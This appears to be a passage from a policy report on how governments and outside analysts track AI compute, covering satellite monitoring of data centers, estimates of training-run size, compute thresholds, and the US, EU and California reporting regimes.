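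Even at the top of this range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute, but the range is too wide to show whether Horinger is larger than its closest Chinese rivals.

The site's history shows how much an observer could have learned in advance. The table gives Epoch AI's date for each step and its estimate of the total in operation afterward.

| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
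|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 opens | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 opens | 351 | 141,000 |

The first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts. The dates are only as precise as the images allow. Building 5 was almost complete on May 12, 2026, and running by August 18, so it started running sometime between those dates.

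Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 again shows that power is an unreliable proxy for compute. It has power doubling but compute rising by only about 74%. Epoch AI assumes that Building 6 will use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and its figures imply that this building will supply less rated compute per megawatt than the others.

### How much of the world's compute the sites hold

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's database covered more than 60 sites and about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. By mid-September it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI, and by early December it had reached 46%. Most of the jump came from finding more sites rather than from new construction, so a government that tracked the database's total from month to month would overestimate how fast compute was growing.

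The coverage figure divides the compute at known sites by the total estimated from chip sales, so errors in either estimate affect it. The two datasets also overlap, because the count of Amazon's chips is based on two Amazon campuses. Agreement between the datasets about Amazon is therefore little evidence that either is right.

The database is weakest on China. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, so the 81,000 at Horinger are a small part of the country's total, and much of the rest is probably spread over smaller sites.

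An earlier dataset relied much less on satellite images. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim compiled data on about 500 AI clusters from announcements, news reports and existing lists. They found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Epoch AI maintains the dataset as its GPU clusters database, which covers an estimated 10% to 20% of global cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The older dataset is useful for history because it goes back further, but the newer one is better for early warning because its analysts revisit the same sites and date each building as it goes up.

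### How much warning construction gives

Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction at the sites Epoch AI tracked took from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

A data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but the average wait for power is four years, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Requests for power may therefore reveal a project before construction begins. In 2024, for example, the American grid operator MISO reported new demand that included many large data centers. But some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity on site, so a government that relied on grid requests would learn about those projects late.

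Developers have strong reasons to build faster. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. It also finds that major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and slowest in Germany. A government that relied on the global average build time would overestimate how much warning it would have of new data centers in the fastest-building countries.

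The amount of warning also depends on when the observer notices the site. Land clearing may give one to three years of warning before the first chips start running, while a finished roof gives about five months. The length of the training run adds to either figure. Projects can also stall, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Company announcements about data centers are a poor substitute for checking the sites. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for Colossus in Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both.

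### Small, scattered and hidden sites

Epoch AI warns that data centers using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. Many data centers are this small. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 831 data center sites under construction worldwide in September 2025, with a combined capacity of just over 23 gigawatts, or an average of 28 megawatts per site. The count includes data centers of every kind, so an analyst looking for small AI sites would also have to rule out many ordinary ones.

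A government looking for a hidden site could search much harder than Epoch AI does. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Their estimate is probably optimistic for some designs. The standard Amazon building has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

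Detecting a data center is also easier than identifying its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes satellite monitoring as feasible within a year but says that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Infrared images could still help show whether a site is running, because chips that work around the clock keep a building at a nearly constant temperature.

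Splitting a project across several sites would make it even harder to detect. Ten sites of 10 megawatts each could hold about as many chips as the 100,000-H100 cluster in the earlier example, which trained a model with 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A single 10-megawatt site would need about two and a half years for the same run. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the ten sites would cost about $3.8 billion. The developer would also have to connect them well enough to work as one machine, and slow links could make training take longer.

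Some researchers have suggested that a country might put data centers underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect them, and considers looking for them by heat, sound and sight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already have methods of detecting underground construction.

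Other kinds of evidence depend less on a site's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests whistleblower programs and records that follow each chip from owner to owner. Both could work even if a developer split its chips among small clusters. The paper also suggests checking the designs of declared data centers for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities.

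Existing ownership records are too incomplete to rule out a covert cluster of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. The other 4.5 million include chips attributed to China as a whole and chips held by smaller companies, some of them unknown. A covert cluster of 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of those 4.5 million.

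Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcing an AI agreement to fail. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for those already in circulation. Without such tracking, satellites can make a large secret project risky to build but can't rule out a small one.

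### Buildings without names on them

Observers may be able to see a data center without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, more than the central estimate for Horinger. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, but says only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. A government could therefore have a good idea of when the site's computing capacity will triple without knowing which company's models it will run.

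A data center's user can also change without any visible construction. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Construction records may have shown which company built the site, but they would not have shown that a competitor was now using it.

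## Estimating the size of individual training runs

A government that knows a data center's size and who uses it still doesn't know how much compute went into any one model. Analysts estimate that amount from either the model itself or the hardware used to train it.

### Two formulas and a fallback

The estimate from the model is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more FLOP, for a total of 6. Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

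Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so an analyst who used the larger number would get an estimate 18 times too high. Analysts therefore need the developer to disclose the number of active parameters as well as the amount of training data.

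The estimate from hardware is the one used earlier for a cluster of 100,000 H100s:

Training compute = chips × time × rated speed × utilization

This formula requires the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilization. Satellite images and press reports can supply some of these without the developer's help, but rarely the utilization. Only 22 models in Epoch AI's analysis of what drives training compute had utilization estimates. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for the main training of two Chinese developers' models, a range that alone changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.3. Run length is no easier to guess, because it keeps changing. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

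When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores are little use as an early signal, because a model must exist before it can be tested. Using them as evidence that compute predicts capability would also be circular, because the estimates depend on that assumption.

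Estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ by about a factor of four, depending on the method. The estimate based on benchmark scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, the middle of those ranges gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures would agree if utilization were about 10%, or if the cluster spent much of its time on other work. The difference matters because US rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which lies between the two estimates.

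### What developers no longer disclose

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, training data and total training compute (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all three, citing competition and safety.

The effect on outside estimates is clear from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate for any of those. Its nine high-precision estimates are all for models from other developers, such as Meta, Nvidia and ByteDance.

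The estimates also became less certain over time. Epoch AI applies its least certain label, "speculative", to three of the ten models that the three companies released in 2023 and 2024, and to seven of the nine they released in the first half of 2025. Secrecy is one reason. Another is that Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because these models also use a lot of compute when answering.

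Epoch AI considers a "confident" estimate in its wider database accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 30 is more than two years. A speculative estimate therefore can't show whether a developer is ahead of its rivals or far behind them.

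Disclosure is patchy outside the leading companies too. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found no indication of which chips were used to train at least 40% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used chips from several companies, but neither says which chips trained which model.

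In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models included some that had advanced the frontier of capability. The disclosure gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public evidence, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Nesov lowered the hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. If McCandlish's statement covers these models, the original guess was at least three times too high. Nesov points out that the statement may not cover Anthropic's largest models, because McCandlish said only "most".

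Leading developers have started to share other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. Neither record shows how much compute the training took.

### How many models have passed the thresholds

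As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the long-run growth rate of five times a year, the record should have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly, or developers have completed larger ones that outsiders can't measure. The evidence from Anthropic supports the first explanation for most of its models but doesn't cover its largest.

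Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models from 12 developers. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Including Grok 4 brings the number above 10²⁶ to three, from two developers. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would pass each threshold. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table compares the paper's median forecasts, with 90% ranges, to Epoch AI's list.

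| Training compute | On the list, mid-2025 | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |

The forecast for 10²⁵ was on track. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2024 was 23, so the count of 33 is almost exactly what they would have expected by mid-2025. The count for 10²⁶ was a little low, but with so few models, one or two misjudged estimates would be enough to explain the difference.

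Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models over 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

The lower half of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026 looks more likely. Most 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the most active frontier developers, fell below the threshold. The assumed 40% share of compute for training released models also looks too high, at least for the one leading developer with a public breakdown.

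### Compute outside the final run

According to press reports based on documents shown to investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on all research and development compute.

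About $480 million of this went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. That is 9.6% of its spending on research and development compute and about 7% of its total compute spending. The other $4.5 billion paid for running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough, partly because the documents included projections for the last quarter. The final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

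Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Three companies are too few to establish a trend, but the share may be falling at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

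In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. An observer who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic had could easily have overestimated its largest run by a factor of ten.

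Reinforcement learning further complicates these estimates. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's spending analysis assumed that, for o3 and similar models, this stage took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. If that is right, a large rise in capability came from less extra compute than the error in most outside estimates.

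Developers can also get more capability from a finished model by spending more on inference, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that if developers rely on extra inference when people use the model, its capability depends partly on how much each user pays, and a training compute threshold may miss a model that becomes dangerous only with a large inference budget. But the paper adds that the first highly capable systems might be so expensive to run that companies could run only a few copies, which would give governments more time to respond.

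Ord also considers developers that use inference internally. A model could reason at length to produce better answers than it normally would, and the developer could then train the next model to give such answers quickly. Repeating this might improve models rapidly before outsiders had seen any of them. The first case gives a government reason to track inference capacity, and the second means it would also need to know what a developer runs internally.

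### Training compute as a first filter

Several governments have tied legal duties to training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), proposing compute as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely. Tests of those models would then determine what their developers have to do. As Kumar and Manning summarize the argument, training compute is easy to quantify and correlates with capability and potential risk.

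Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released less than a year earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. Better data, later stages of training and extra compute at inference can make a small model more capable than a larger one. She recommended that regulators adjust any threshold over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

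Later releases have mostly supported Hooker's argument as it applies to individual models. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

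Heim and Koessler's case is stronger if the aim is to find developers. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. So did Aramco and Inflection, which were not leading developers, but a few extra names are acceptable in a first filter. Missing a capable developer is more serious, and the list included no models from DeepSeek.

Setting the threshold is difficult because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while growing training compute is a reason to raise it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch it. But developers also keep training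 larger models, so even a fixed threshold would cover more of them over time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect about 15 new models a year to exceed it, a number a regulator could manage. With Grok 4 as the largest run, though, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and some of the Claude models that used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP might fall below it.

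A threshold on run size also gives little warning of better algorithms. Barnett looked at 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that about half came from experiments that needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This figure understates the research effort, because published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But it suggests that a developer could find an important improvement without a training run large enough to meet any proposed threshold.

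backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. At 40% utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in just under ten months. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful capabilities require. A covert developer would also need Anthropic's methods, and discovering them independently could take far more compute than the final run.

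Total compute use may now be a better way to identify frontier developers than the size of any one training run. Anthropic would have ranked near the top by compute spending in 2026, even if all its models had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

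## What governments have learned from mandatory reports and official surveys

Developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, so outside analysts have to estimate it. A government can order developers to disclose it. The United States did so for about a year, the European Union has done so since August 2025, and California has a narrower law.

| Scheme | Threshold | When developers report | What officials learn about compute |
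|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of January 2024 | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | When the government asks | Training plans and large clusters |
| Proposed US rule of September 2024 (never took effect) | The same | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | The same, with regular updates |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will | That the model passes it, with evidence; total compute on request |
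| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Mainly when they release a model | Little beyond the fact that the law applies |

### What American officials asked for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups. Companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model from theft. The term means a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

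The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to compel answers. This 1950 law lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan in a talk at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The department issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024.

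That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) defines a large cluster as machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. The order had counted only machines in a single data center. The proposal dropped that condition, a change that would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings.

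The cluster threshold is ambiguous because the notice doesn't specify a number format. An H100 is rated twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a cluster would cross the threshold at about 50,500 H100s using the 8-bit rating or 101,000 using the 16-bit rating. In either format, a cluster at the threshold could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilization.

Companies would have reported in the middle of January, April, July and October, and each report would have covered anything planned for the following six months. A company that planned to start a 90-day run in early October would have had to report it by April 15, almost nine months before the run ended. But a company that decided on April 16 to start a two-month run immediately would not have had to report it until July 15, a month after the run ended. The longer warning is more realistic for the largest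 runs, because developers have to arrange the chips well in advance.

After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover training activities, security, ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous flaws. The required topics did not include a run's total compute, though the bureau could have asked for it. Companies would also have had to confirm, for seven quarters after their last report, that they had no new activity above the thresholds, an assurance that satellite images can't provide.

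### What reached officials before the scheme ended

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. It doesn't give the number of companies or describe their plans. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to national defense.

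The bureau's notice in the Federal Register gives a rough idea of what officials knew. Eight months after the mandatory survey went out, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also stated that the model threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use, citing a public Epoch AI study.

Officials may have known more than the public, but they couldn't have quoted the survey answers. The range may have been deliberately vague, or the clusters companies reported may have fallen below the formal threshold. Either way, the survey didn't produce a better public count than Epoch AI's.

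President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as Reuters reported in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). This halted the requirement to submit safety test results, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that the Biden administration never finalized the quarterly rule, so Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped it, along with a proposal for cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs.

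Trump's replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old order that conflicted with the new policy. Some Republicans in Congress had already objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting this information. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form.

The scheme ended just before it would have become most useful. Both models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP came out after the revocation. Under the quarterly rule, officials would have known whether each training run crossed the threshold, probably before it finished.

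The same rule would work less well now, because it would not cover the training runs for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The cluster threshold would still cover the biggest sites, since Stargate Abilene has about 20 times the required computing power when measured on 8-bit numbers. But the duty to report a cluster falls on whoever acquires, develops or possesses it, and some leading developers rent most of their compute. A developer that rented its chips and kept every run below 10²⁶ operations might have had nothing to report.

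### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, according to the European Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). Article 52 of the Act (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm) requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must include evidence that the model meets the threshold, and can also argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. If a developer fails to notify it, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing a systemic risk.

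According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duty to notify applies from August 2, 2025. Developers can give notice before training ends because they have to set aside compute in advance and usually know how large a run will be.

Even a developer that waited to notify the Commission until it crossed the threshold would give officials some warning of a very large run. The earlier example's cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. The developer would then have two weeks to file the notice, so the Commission would hear about the run by day 17 of 90. But if a run only just exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that waited could finish training before the notice was due.

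The Act also gives officials access to training compute figures, the data outside analysts most want. Developers must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can request it. An official with the documentation would not have to guess a model's training compute, as Nesov did for Anthropic's models.

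The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers a stronger reason to notify on time, so the Commission's records should become more complete.

A reliable public count of notifications is hard to find. European Commission guidance says only that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, while Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 12 developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap is weak evidence that anyone failed to notify, because the Commission may have been speaking loosely and some of the 12 may not offer their models in the EU.

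California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reveal much less about compute. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define which models they cover, but neither requires developers to publish how much compute they used. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, even if they have only started training a model above the threshold. When a company publishes one, an observer can guess that it has trained or started training such a model, but the guess could be wrong because companies can also publish frameworks voluntarily.

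### Electricity reports as a side route

Governments also collect information about data centers for reasons unrelated to AI capability. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires yearly reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is enough for about 390 H100s by the conversion used earlier. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which is 20 times the directive's threshold.

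It could therefore help with the small, scattered sites that satellite analysts miss, where operators comply. But it exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. Barnett expects a similar problem with international tracking, because governments may not want anyone to monitor chips in their military data centers.

Energy reports are only a rough guide to compute, because the amount of compute a megawatt supports depends heavily on the chips. But figures for actual electricity use do show how heavily an owner is using a site. An analyst with satellite images can see that the cooling fans are running, but not how much electricity the site uses.

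In the United States, Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on the environmental footprint of AI data centers above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). If the threshold refers to IT power, a site of that size could hold about 39,000 H100s, or 62,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio. That is close to the lower reading of the old cluster threshold. If passed, the law could therefore give the government much of the list of large sites that the 2023 order was meant to produce, but not the names of the developers using them.

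Yearly reports are slow for tracking AI compute. A site that opens in January might not appear in official figures until the following year, and the world's stock of AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold in that time. Reports of planned demand would give more warning. In July 2026, Senator Warner's office (2026) proposed that companies building or running data centers be fully transparent about their energy and water needs, so that states and residents can make better decisions. If companies had to state those needs before construction, national officials could also use the figures to see which sites were planned.

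### Who uses the information

Under the earlier system, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected reports on training plans and clusters, while its AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models under voluntary agreements. By October 2024 the institute had agreements with two leading developers and had tested one new model before its release, according to the Commerce Department. A national security memorandum that month authorized the institute to work with intelligence agencies.

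Robusto explains that the institute survived the end of Biden's order because the Commerce Department had created it under other powers. The government therefore kept an office that could test finished models but lost its regular source of information about future ones.

American officials have since gained more influence over model releases. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps in 2026 amount to a de facto licensing system, even though Trump's June 2 executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and to measure how far AI is improving itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A government that reviews models just before release may learn a lot about their capabilities, but only late in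 their development.

In Europe, the AI Office receives the notifications and monitors technological and industrial developments. The UK government set up its AI Security Institute without the power to demand reports from developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists the institute among the bodies that have used compute thresholds. But a threshold does little to reveal unknown models if companies choose what to disclose.

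### What officials could learn that outsiders can't

Officials with the power to demand answers can find out which developer will use a cluster, when it plans to start a run and how much compute the run will take. Public trackers often have to guess these details. There is little public evidence that officials have used this advantage to understand the industry better, though they may know more than they publish. Like the American bureau, the European Commission cites Epoch AI for a basic figure, the tens of millions of euros it costs to train a model at the 10²⁵ threshold.

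The schemes also concentrate on training runs and clusters, but much of what governments need to know is how developers divide their compute among different uses. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer could move a large share of its chips from serving customers to research without starting a run above any reporting threshold or building a new cluster.

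This matters most if AI systems begin doing much of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, found that developers often use new models internally before releasing them. It also warns that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Evidence about this comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and the first transparency laws don't focus on it.

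Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to close this gap by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Compute figures would make such disclosures more useful. If a company reported each quarter how it divided its chips among research, training and serving customers, officials could see a shift toward automated research while it was happening. Toner and colleagues caution that even good data might not settle experts' disagreement about whether progress will accelerate or level off.

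Official reports also depend on companies' honesty, so someone has to check them. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect records and premises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a less intrusive method: an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

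Public trackers can also help officials check what companies report. If a company's declared clusters held far fewer chips than sales records and satellite images implied, officials would know which sites to ask about.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give American officials some information about compute, mostly as a by-product of other duties. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office specifies that this total includes later substantial modifications, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by leaving reinforcement learning out of the count. The bill would also create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report incidents,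 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Officials would learn from these reports what had gone wrong with a model, but not necessarily how much compute was used to train it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Representative Trahan's office, also defines "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Spending figures could help officials identify leading developers that keep most of their runs below 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic did in 2026.

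A 2025 bill would give officials more direct evidence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request. Officials could then use the numbers of active parameters and training tokens to calculate the main run's compute themselves, with the formula in the previous section. They would still need the developer's records to account for reinforcement learning, and they might not get any of this until after training.

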